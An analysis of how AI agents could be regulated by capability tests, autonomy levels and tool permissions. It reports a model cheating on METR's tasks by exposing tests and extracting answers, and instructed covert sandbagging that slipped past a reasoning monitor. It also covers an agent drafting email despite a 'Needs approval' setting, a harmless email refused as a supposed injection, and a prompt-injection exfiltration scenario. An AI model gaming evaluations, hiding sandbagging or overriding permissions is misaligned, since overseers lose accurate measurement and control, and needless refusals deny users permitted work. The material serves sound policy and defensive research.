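The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. These features affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our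 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

A law that applied to any model scoring above 80 percent would cover Astra with one harness and miss it with the other. A developer whose model scored near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the weaker harness. Even if the law specified a harness, a customer could later build a better one and draw out abilities the developer never saw in testing. Different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

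The two harnesses serve different purposes, so the gap doesn't make the scores arbitrary. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Provider Adapter scores are more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a well-equipped user could achieve. Legislators could ask for results from the strongest harness available, but someone would have to keep checking which one that was.

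The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so neither score measures danger. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of how much testing conditions can affect scores, but the effect on a test of cyberattacks might be smaller or larger.

### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

Even with a fixed harness, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for ten hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so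 much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
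|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether it covered Sol would depend on a scoring convention. Legislators could write the convention into the law, but under METR's usual method, the true figure could still plausibly be on either side of 24 hours. Tasks that take a person at most a day also provide little information about horizons of several weeks.

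METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. A regulator might likewise be able to place a model above or below a broad threshold without a reliable number.

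The weakness is that the other benchmark results came from OpenAI. The company also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI didn't change the conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may act differently than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, looked for signs of this in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour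 were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute attached a similar warning to its own simulations of Astra leaving its assigned scope.

It's hard to tell how much difference this awareness makes. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and found 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra than with Sol. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. But when OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

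These experiments concern how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it is able to do. Evaluation awareness distorts a capability test if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed its models Astra and Sol to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the accuracy of both fell from about 85 percent to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 percent of Astra's. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative.

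Evaluation awareness therefore undermines a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Astra's browser exploit worked, and would have worked whether or not the model thought the exercise was real. If Astra had failed to produce one, OpenAI would have had to determine whether the model was unable or unwilling to. A law that relaxed controls after a model did badly on dangerous tasks would rely on the less trustworthy kind of evidence.

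### Acting on an uncertain result

These problems are a good reason not to write a particular test score into a statute. They don't establish premise 2, because a rule can rest on a judgement about capability that allows for errors in the tests. Tests understate a model's capability when the harness is weak or the model refuses or sandbags, and overstate it when the model has already seen the answers or gets credit for cheating. A regulator can therefore treat a test result as a minimum, check suspiciously high scores with fresh tasks, and require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

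OpenAI followed roughly this approach when it restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before confirming its Critical designation. The company would have lost some time if the later tests had not supported the designation, but waiting for them would have left a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for those weeks.

Precaution becomes less useful if the tests stop distinguishing between models, so someone has to keep producing harder tests. OpenAI has already retired the tests it used for the High cyber level because models had become too good at them. If every new model does well on every available test, developers will never be able to rule out that a model has reached the threshold, so it will apply to all new models.

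A regulator who prefers access rules still needs some estimate of capability to decide how strict the rules should be. In one of OpenAI's new tests, models try to break through software similar to what the company uses to isolate its own systems. Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against 10. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind this software, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could escape. But an isolated environment that is good enough for one agent may be inadequate for its successor even if both have the same permissions, and an inspector who looked only at permissions couldn't detect the problem.

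Limits on access were among the requirements that Astra's capabilities triggered. Because of what it found the model could do, OpenAI restricted the networks and tools that Astra could reach during development, and then restricted which customers could use its cyber abilities. This is a reason to combine capability thresholds with limits on access instead of replacing one with the other. But OpenAI chose the threshold, judged the evidence, and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. A regulator who wanted to make those decisions would need access to the model before release, for much longer than the three days that Apollo had.

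## Measuring how much an agent does without a person

Premise 4 is that lawmakers can specify how autonomous an agent may be and regulators can enforce the limit. Writing such a rule requires a way to measure autonomy. Training compute is measured in FLOP and capability in test scores, but autonomy has no obvious unit, and researchers have proposed very different ways to grade it.

### Autonomy as a design choice

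*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Under this definition, the developer chooses how autonomous an agent is. The developer can make a very capable model consult the user before every action, or let a mediocre model do a simple task alone.

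The essay also separates autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools, so it overlaps heavily with access. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day in the background of a program without anyone checking its results.

Autonomy and capability will probably rise together, because companies are likely to leave an agent alone for longer when it makes fewer mistakes. The essay accepts that capability can influence autonomy. But a law could still limit one without limiting the other, and the argument for regulating autonomy depends only on that.

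The definition does not always measure human control, because the essay counts an AI system as a user if that system made the request. If one agent hands a task to a second agent, and the second consults the first before every step, the second has low autonomy under this definition even though no person has approved anything. A law would have to specify that only a person's involvement counts.

### Levels based on the user's role

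The essay grades agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials, resolves problems the agent can't, and signs off on consequential actions |
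| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

The essay describes one agent doing the same research task at each level, with the same model and tools, to show that these levels don't depend on capability. At level 1, the user finds reports and the agent summarises them on request. At level 5, the agent finds the literature and data, writes the code to analyse them, and returns a finished report.

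The essay proposes that developers obtain "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company would issue the certificate after testing the agent and checking the developer's evidence. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though minor updates could go through faster.

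To find an agent's level, testers would choose a pass mark and have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. An agent that passes is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a person approving or rejecting its actions, then with a person giving it advice, and so on with more involvement each time until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

This test partly measures capability, which the essay treats as separate from autonomy. A weak agent that needs advice to pass would be rated level 3, even if its deployer planned to run it unsupervised. A better harness could also raise the same model's level, just as it can raise a benchmark score. For a legal limit, it would be more useful to check what the software allows, such as whether the agent can send a payment before a person approves it. According to the essay, inspecting an agent's code is an easy first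 check but doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

### Levels for deciding who is liable

The think tank Interface developed its levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a vehicle isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself. The manufacturer or software developer is liable instead. A 2018 act protects the user from civil claims, and insurers pay the victims, then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

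Interface applies the same principle to agents, assigning more liability to whoever has more control. An agent's place on its five levels depends on who decides when and how the agent acts, how general its tasks are, and which tools and environments it can reach. The user keeps most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, where the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, but developers bear more of it at level 5, where the agent acts almost independently.

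The brief is inconsistent about the levels between these. In the summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in the body, the user remains liable up to level 3 and the shift begins at level 4. This matters because many commercial agents that ask for approval at important moments would probably fall around these levels.

Interface warns that if its principle meant less control always brought less liability, a user could deploy the most autonomous agent available and expect to escape blame for whatever it did. It would therefore keep users responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent with reasonable care. Interface also acknowledges that the vehicle law requires official authorisation before a self-driving vehicle can go on the road, a safeguard that agents lack. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on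 British roads, so there was little evidence on how well the law's liability rules worked.

A vague autonomy scale is less of a problem for assigning liability than for determining which products a law covers. A court looks at one incident after it has happened and can work out from the logs who was in control at the time. But a company has to place its product on the scale in advance to know whether the law applies.

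### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a more quantitative approach, which is to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with agents that could cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe.

He reasons that developers can recognise and exclude harmful individual actions, and that a short series of harmless actions isn't much riskier than the same actions in isolation. But nobody can be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised to reach a goal, so he thinks the law must prohibit such sequences.

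In its simplest form, his rule for setting the limit is:

- Suppose that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions is known to have very low risk.
- Then every sequence of up to T actions has low risk, and agents may take T actions in a row.

Before allowing T + 1 actions, a regulator needs enough experience with sequences of T actions to show that their risk is "very low" and not just "low". If "low" were enough, the regulator could repeat the argument until the limit reached a million, with no new evidence.

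Osogami considers training compute a fairly reliable guide to the risks of most existing language models, but not to those of agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. He also rejects a limit on run-time compute, for four reasons. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time compute than with training compute. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, which makes it unclear where a run ends. And if an agent keeps learning as it works, there is no clear line between running it and training it.

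Actions are practical to measure because an agent's software can record every one it takes. Earlier researchers tried to measure an agent's impact by how much it changed its surroundings, which requires knowing the state of those surroundings. This works in a simple simulated grid but not on the open internet.

However, some of Osogami's objections to run-time compute could apply to his own measure. A company could split a long task among many agents that each stay below the limit. The law would then need a rule for when several agents' actions count as one sequence.

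### Applying the measures to a payments agent

Suppose a company's bookkeeper uses an agent to pay suppliers. At first, she picks an invoice, the agent fills in the payment form, and she checks the form and sends the money. After a few months, she lets the agent work through the invoices and send payments, but it must ask her to approve anything above $1,000. Later, the agent schedules all payments for the months ahead and changes the dates as the company's cash balance changes. It never asks her for anything, though she can read the log and switch it off.

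| Measure | Fills in forms | Sends payments, with approval above $1,000 | Schedules payments alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*) | Level 1, operator | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer |
| Liability level (Interface) | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 or 4 | Unclear |
| Actions in a row (Osogami) | A few | Dozens | Possibly one |

The essay's levels match the bookkeeper's sense that she is doing less and less. They are easy to apply here because her role is clear at each stage.

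It is less clear which of Interface's levels fits the scheduling agent. The agent decides when and how to act, which points to level 5, but it does one narrow task inside one payment system, which points to level 1 or 2. Interface treats control, generality and access as if they rise together, but this agent has a lot of autonomy and little access outside that system. If the agent paid a supplier twice, a court would probably care more about who controlled the payment than about the agent's level.

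Counting actions can rank tasks in the wrong order. An agent paying 20 small invoices in a morning might open each one, fill in the form and send the payment, taking 60 actions without approval. Setting up a monthly rent payment is a single action, though the bank then sends the money 12 times a year. A regulator could count each payment instead, but would then have to decide what counts as one action for every kind of task.

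Osogami's assumption that individual actions are harmless also fits payments poorly, since a single transfer of the company's whole balance to a fraudster would be a disaster for the company. The assumption is more plausible for the global catastrophes he wants to prevent.

None of the measures accounts for how much money is involved. An agent that buys office coffee and one that moves a pension fund's assets could have the same level of autonomy, but regulators would treat them differently.

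### The US bank regulator's guide

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, considers the size of the possible harm together with autonomy. On 4 November 2026, it issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a guide for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, including ordinary systems. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had yet published a framework specific to AI.

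The agency was already familiar with the idea of grading AI by autonomy. In June 2024, its acting head, Michael Hsu, said that banks tend to use a technology first as an input to human decisions, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that carries out its own decisions. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he warned that the consequences of weak controls increase steeply at each stage, and that banks should have controls in place before moving to the next.

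Under the OCC's guide (2026), examiners may classify a bank's use of AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to the system, and the degree of human oversight. The guide explicitly puts these factors ahead of technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based program authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

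The OCC's example supports premise 3, but its two systems differ in both autonomy and access. The simple program, unlike the advanced model, can move money, so the example doesn't show how much of the extra risk comes from acting without approval and how much from being connected to a payment system. An examiner may not need to separate these two sources of risk, but a legislator choosing a single trigger for regulation would need to.

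The guide has four illustrative risk tiers, numbered in the opposite direction to the autonomy levels above, with Tier 1 the highest risk. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists instant credit decisions and payment bots that act on their own as examples of Tier 1.

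Examiners can also consider whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data is, which permissions the system has, and whether anyone can trace how it reached a result. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the guide contains no mandatory formula for combining these factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier. Two examiners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent.

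The guide covers AI that a bank buys as well as AI that it builds. According to PYMNTS, examiners may ask whether a contract specifies who pays when a tool causes harm, and whether the supplier must warn the bank before changing how the tool works. A supplier might add AI features to a product that the bank has used for years, and the bank might not notice the new risks. An agent's autonomy could increase this way without anyone at the bank deciding that it should.

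The guide has very little legal force. The OCC states in its bulletin that the guide creates no enforceable standards or new expectations and that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the guide mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. An examiner who finds a serious problem at a bank can issue a "matter requiring attention", but departing from the guide isn't enough to justify one, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The examiner would need to find a violation of existing law or a threat to the bank's safety and soundness.

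Banks will probably pay attention to it anyway, because it tells them what their examiners may ask about. It also fills a gap, because the OCC's April 2026 guidance on the risks of banks' models left out generative and agentic AI.

The guide is relevant but weak evidence for the forecast that regulators are moving towards autonomy and access. In it, the OCC, a federal regulator, ranks risk by autonomy and consequences instead of technical sophistication. But the guide places no new duty on any bank, and the OCC already supervised these banks, so it didn't need a trigger to decide who was covered.

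The same fact limits what the guide shows about premise 4. The OCC can work with rough tiers because its examiners visit banks, read their records and use their judgement. Most companies that deploy agents have no such examiner, so a law that applied to all of them would need a clearer test, especially if breaking it led to a fine.

### How much autonomy companies allow

The number of companies that use agents is a poor measure of how autonomous those agents are. In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in October 2026, 80 percent of the 105 full respondents had deployed AI agents, but the agents mostly supported decisions that people made and executed. A law that applied to the use of any agent would have covered about 84 of these respondents, far more than a law that applied only to highly autonomous agents.

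This is a point in favour of using autonomy to trigger regulation, since it would spare companies whose agents do little on their own. But financial firms are already regulated and have good reason to be careful with customers' money. The survey can't show how much autonomy agents have in less regulated businesses, or when programmers let them run commands on their own computers.

Cost may also push financial firms towards more autonomy. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at MongoDB, a database company that sells software to businesses building AI systems, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the agent's variable running costs, while the model's tokens made up 20 to 25 percent. Halving human oversight would therefore cut these costs by more than a third.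 Pan notes that the figures will vary between tasks, but a bank with costs like these would have an obvious reason to require fewer human approvals.

### When autonomy changes during a task

A user can change an agent's autonomy in seconds. The bookkeeper might approve ten payments one by one, get tired of it, and tell the agent to send the rest without asking. The agent would move from level 4 towards level 5 with the same model, tools and task, so a rule that assigned each product a single level would misclassify it for part of the batch.

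One solution is to regulate a product by the highest level of autonomy it allows, as an autonomy certificate would. The developer would then know the product's level before release. But every agent with a setting to skip approvals would be put in a high level, even if its users never turn the setting on. Developers might respond by removing the setting. A regulator might want that for agents that make payments, but it would inconvenience someone using an agent to tidy files in an isolated folder.

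Certificates are also harder to maintain when agents change often. An agent that connects to a new tool every week would need a new certificate every week, unless the certifying body treated most changes as minor. Pan writes in The Business Times that he asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's permissions while it is working, in response to new conditions. The banker found the question hard and said it needed more study.

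Changing autonomy is less of a problem for liability. British vehicle law already allows a vehicle to hand control back to a person, if the person has enough time and warning to take it. Interface suggests that prompts and override features could manage handovers between agents and people, and that developers could log each one. If the bookkeeper switched off approvals at 10:15 and the agent made a bad payment at 10:20, the log would show who was in control.

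A limit on consecutive actions would adjust even more easily, since the software could count actions as the agent works. A person's approval would presumably reset the count, whatever the user's settings. But this would work only if the person had considered what they were approving.

### When approval becomes routine

People who approve many requests may stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this "rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. It also raises the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade a user who has stopped paying attention to approve riskier actions.

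Suppose one person has to review 300 requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the reviewer approves 299 of them, the agent may be very reliable or the reviewer may not be looking. The approval rate is the same either way, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether the oversight works. Yet this agent would count as less autonomous than one that acts alone under all the measures above.

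The essay describes a related weakness in some AI companies' safety policies, which treat the ability to complete a dangerous task without help as a warning sign. But an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs no help.

According to PYMNTS, the OCC's guide doesn't count merely clicking "approve" as real oversight, and reviewers need the skills, information and power to reject or stop what the AI is doing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) also emphasises the practical ability to intervene. Crowell & Moring advises banks that records of approvals and interventions could help prove their oversight was effective.

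Review records would be more convincing if they included the reviewer's reasons and the time spent on each request. A bank could also insert a few requests it knows are wrong, such as a payment to an account number that doesn't match the supplier's, and count how many its reviewers catch. This would measure attention directly, but it would give reviewers more requests to check.

Pan would ask for human approval less often, reserving it for cases such as suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, and would let agents assemble documents within tight permissions. He accepts that the industry still needs evidence on where human review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. Some checkpoints may be worth keeping for accountability, even if reviewers rarely change anything.

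Having the agent ask less often works only if the important requests still reach a person. An agent that decides for itself what is important enough to ask about may misjudge it, and the essay describes identifying consequential actions as another unsolved problem. A fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, payment software could refuse to send more than a set amount to a new recipient until a person approves it. The limit would have to apply to the day's total, or the agent could split a large payment into small ones.

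An inspector could check both the setting and the log of approvals. A law written this way would specify which actions the agent may take alone, so it wouldn't need to assign the agent a level of autonomy.

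## Limits on an agent's tools and data

Premise 4 requires that lawmakers can specify permissions, such as a list of actions an agent may take alone, and that software applies them reliably even when an outsider tries to make the agent break them. Researchers have built many systems for this purpose, and some have tested these systems by attacking them.

### One email, from request to decision

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 permission systems for agents and tried out five commercial agents. They divide a permission system into three stages. In specification, someone states what the agent may do. In derivation, the system turns that statement, or the user's request, into rules that software can apply. In enforcement, the system checks each action the agent attempts against those rules.

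Suppose Priya, a customer, emails a small company to ask about her March invoice. Maria, who works in accounts, tells her agent to answer Priya and attach the invoice. When Maria set up the agent, she allowed it to read her inbox and the company's files and to write to existing customers, but required it to ask her before writing to anyone new.

The system derives narrower rules for this task from her request. The agent may open Priya's message and the March invoice, and send one message to Priya's address. The system should set these rules before the agent opens the message, because text written by someone else could influence them after that.

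Priya's message includes text she copied from a website, in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The agent mistakes the instruction for one from Maria and tries to follow it. The enforcement software checks each tool call before the tool runs.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Priya's message | Allowed | The task's rules include it |
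| Open the March invoice | Allowed | The task's rules include it |
| Open the customer list | Blocked | The task's rules don't include it |
| Write to the stranger's address | Held until Maria approves | New recipient |
| Send Priya the invoice | Allowed | The task's rules include it |

The software only compares a file name or an address with the rules. It doesn't need to detect an attack on the company, so it would also stop the agent from opening the customer list by mistake.

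The systems in the review differ a lot in how much work they require from someone like Maria. Six let users write their policies in ordinary language. Another five require no written policy and predict one from the context, such as the user's request. At the other extreme, AgentSpec lets users write a policy as program code, which gives them complete control if they can program. The less Maria writes, the more the system has to infer about what she wants, and a wrong inference could give the agent access to the customer list again.

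### Fixed rules or a second model

In 12 of the 21 systems, enforcement is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code or the user decides whether each action complies, with no AI model involved in the decision. The code produces the same result for the same request every time, and a company can test it and an inspector can read it. It could still contain bugs, and Michael and Roesner found no system whose developers had proved mathematically that its enforcement works.

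Other systems have a second AI model judge whether an action complies. This helps in cases nobody wrote a rule for. If Priya also asked for her February invoice, the rules above would block it, while a judge model could allow it as a reasonable request. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule protects most people, but it hinders someone who wants to book through a specialist travel service.

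However, the judge is also a language model, so the hidden instruction that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. The judge might also approve an action that it had previously refused.

Michael and Roesner found AI reviewers both too permissive and too strict when they tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offers three settings for each permission, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused, on safety grounds, to send a harmless email that the researchers had worded like a typical prompt injection.

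An unsent draft does no harm, and both companies may have changed their products since. The problem is more serious for premise 4, because an inspector who saw "Needs approval" would reasonably but wrongly conclude that a person approves every action. Michael and Roesner couldn't look inside the products, so they inferred how the settings worked from what the agents did. A regulator would need the legal power to see more than the agents' behavior.

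The other products also gave users less control than they appeared to. In ordinary chat mode, a permission policy made ChatGPT ask for approval of every action. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. Old sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. OpenAI's Codex was the most transparent about its AI reviewer, which is off by default, but a user who turns it on has to accept it for every tool in the session.

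### Why phone permissions suit agents badly

Many commercial agents use permission systems modeled on those of phones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. A phone app can list the data it wants when the user installs it, because its developer already knows what the app does. An agent works out what it needs only after it receives a request, so a user who sets permissions at installation has to guess. If the user grants too little access, the agent can't finish many tasks, but granting enough for those tasks gives it far more data than most tasks require.

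Phone apps now mostly request permission when they need something, such as the user's location, and each app makes only a handful of these requests. To book one flight, an agent might need a name, a date of birth, a passport number, a payment card and a calendar. If it asked for each one, the user would save little time and might stop reading the requests, as people do when they have to approve too many actions. Wu and colleagues think permissions granted at installation could still suit the first step of connecting an agent to an account.

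For everything after that, they propose an assistant that learns a user's choices and makes similar decisions for the user. To test whether people's choices are predictable, they recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and excluded two for invalid answers. Each participant trained an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a travel service. Participants could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once or always refuse. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that it didn't need.

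No participant always shared exactly the data that the task required. Participants shared too much far more often than too little, and only 3 percent never shared unnecessary data. When they mistakenly believed that the assistant needed something, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. They were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld their social security numbers in about 46 percent of cases. Most of these people would not have achieved least privilege if they had set an agent's permissions themselves.

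Wu and colleagues' prediction system gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and recommendations based on what similar users chose. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, and it was right 85.1 percent of the time, but a system that always agreed to share would have been right 69 percent of the time. The system would have granted 15.2 percent of the requests that participants refused and refused 14.8 percent of those they granted. When it decided only high-confidence cases, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

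Prediction would probably be harder in real use. The test included only decisions that participants had made permanent with "always" or "never", which on average covered only about 45 percent of the requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again. The data were also imaginary, so a wrong choice had no consequences for them. Because the system predicts what a user would allow, even a perfectly accurate version would reproduce the user's oversharing. It could reduce the number of prompts, but it wouldn't produce least privilege.

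### Tests of defences against prompt injection

Prompt injection is the main reason to enforce limits without relying on the agent's judgement. Researchers usually score a defence against it on two measures, which *AttriGuard* (2026) defines. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes. Both are necessary because a defence that blocked every action would have an attack success rate of zero but make the agent useless.

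Many defences have been tested only against a fixed set of malicious instructions, which makes them look better than they are. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to automate this rewording and tested ten leading defences against it. Some add protective wording to the agent's prompt, some filter what the agent reads, and others restrict the system around the model. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, five of the defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks. The reworded attacks got past all of them except Progent, a permission system that checks the agent's tool calls against written rules.

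*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), by another team, tested Progent with an open-weight model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time in a simulated Slack workspace, 19 percent in a banking application, and never in an office application. With Progent, the average across the three was 4.2 percent. An attack the team designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, but this was a single handwritten type of attack, and a more persistent attacker might find a better one.

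The protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 47.5 to 20.8 percent in the Slack workspace and from 56.3 to 28.5 percent in the office application, where no attack had succeeded even without it. The agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stronger model might cope better with the restrictions, but few companies would voluntarily accept a loss like this. That is an argument for making such limits mandatory, though a mandate could also make agents much less useful.

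Training a model to resist attacks may reduce an agent's usefulness less than restricting its tools. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes training models to consider whether each instruction is relevant to the user's task, using examples from a simulated attacker rewarded for variety. Against six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on another, and the agents kept most of their ability to complete tasks. The models and attacks differed from those in the Progent tests, so the figures don't show which defence is better, but they do show that a defence inside the model can withstand attackers who adapt. A regulator would find this defence harder to check than written rules, because an inspector would have to run more attacks instead of reading the rules.

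A simple output filter has the best record, though in a different setting. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers attacked models directly through the prompt to make them disclose protected information. The filter let none of it through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. An agent is harder to filter than a chatbot because it can do damage without disclosing anything, for example by deleting a file.

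Defences of this kind help little when the user has asked the agent to do whatever a message says. If Maria tells her agent to carry out the instructions in Priya's email, the stranger's instruction is arguably one of them. *AttriGuard* leaves such tasks out of its evaluation.

### What 99 percent protection means over many attempts

Suppose that a filter stops 99 percent of malicious messages, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that an attacker sends 100. The chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

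1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. After 500 messages, it is more than 99 percent. Anyone can write to an email assistant for almost nothing, so an attacker could easily send that many.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula suggests. In the tests that ran for hundreds of rounds, attackers typically probed for a long time before they suddenly broke through. But a filter that recognises a trick may stop it every time. *AutoDojo* found that attacks worked much better on some tasks than on others, so an average success rate of 1 percent could mean that most tasks are safe and a few are very vulnerable.

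A company whose agent reads messages from strangers should expect an attack to get through eventually. What the attacker gains then depends on the agent's permissions, which is the strongest reason to limit access even where a filter against attacks works well.

### Harmless permissions that leak data together

Maria's agent was fairly safe because its rules covered one small task. Many email assistants have standing permission to read private data, to read content written by strangers, and to send messages. Each permission is ordinary for an assistant, so an inspector who checked them one at a time might approve all three.

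| What the agent can do | What a stranger's hidden instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read private data and strangers' content | A false or distorted answer, but no way to send the data out |
| Read strangers' content and send messages | Unwanted messages, but no private data to put in them |
| Read private data and send messages | Nothing, because the agent never reads the instruction |
| All three | Private data sent to the stranger |

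Removing any one of the three would prevent this leak, but it would also make the assistant much less useful, since people want it to read a customer's question, look up the answer and reply. The ability to send data is also hard to remove completely, because an agent that looks something up through an outside service has to send that service some data.

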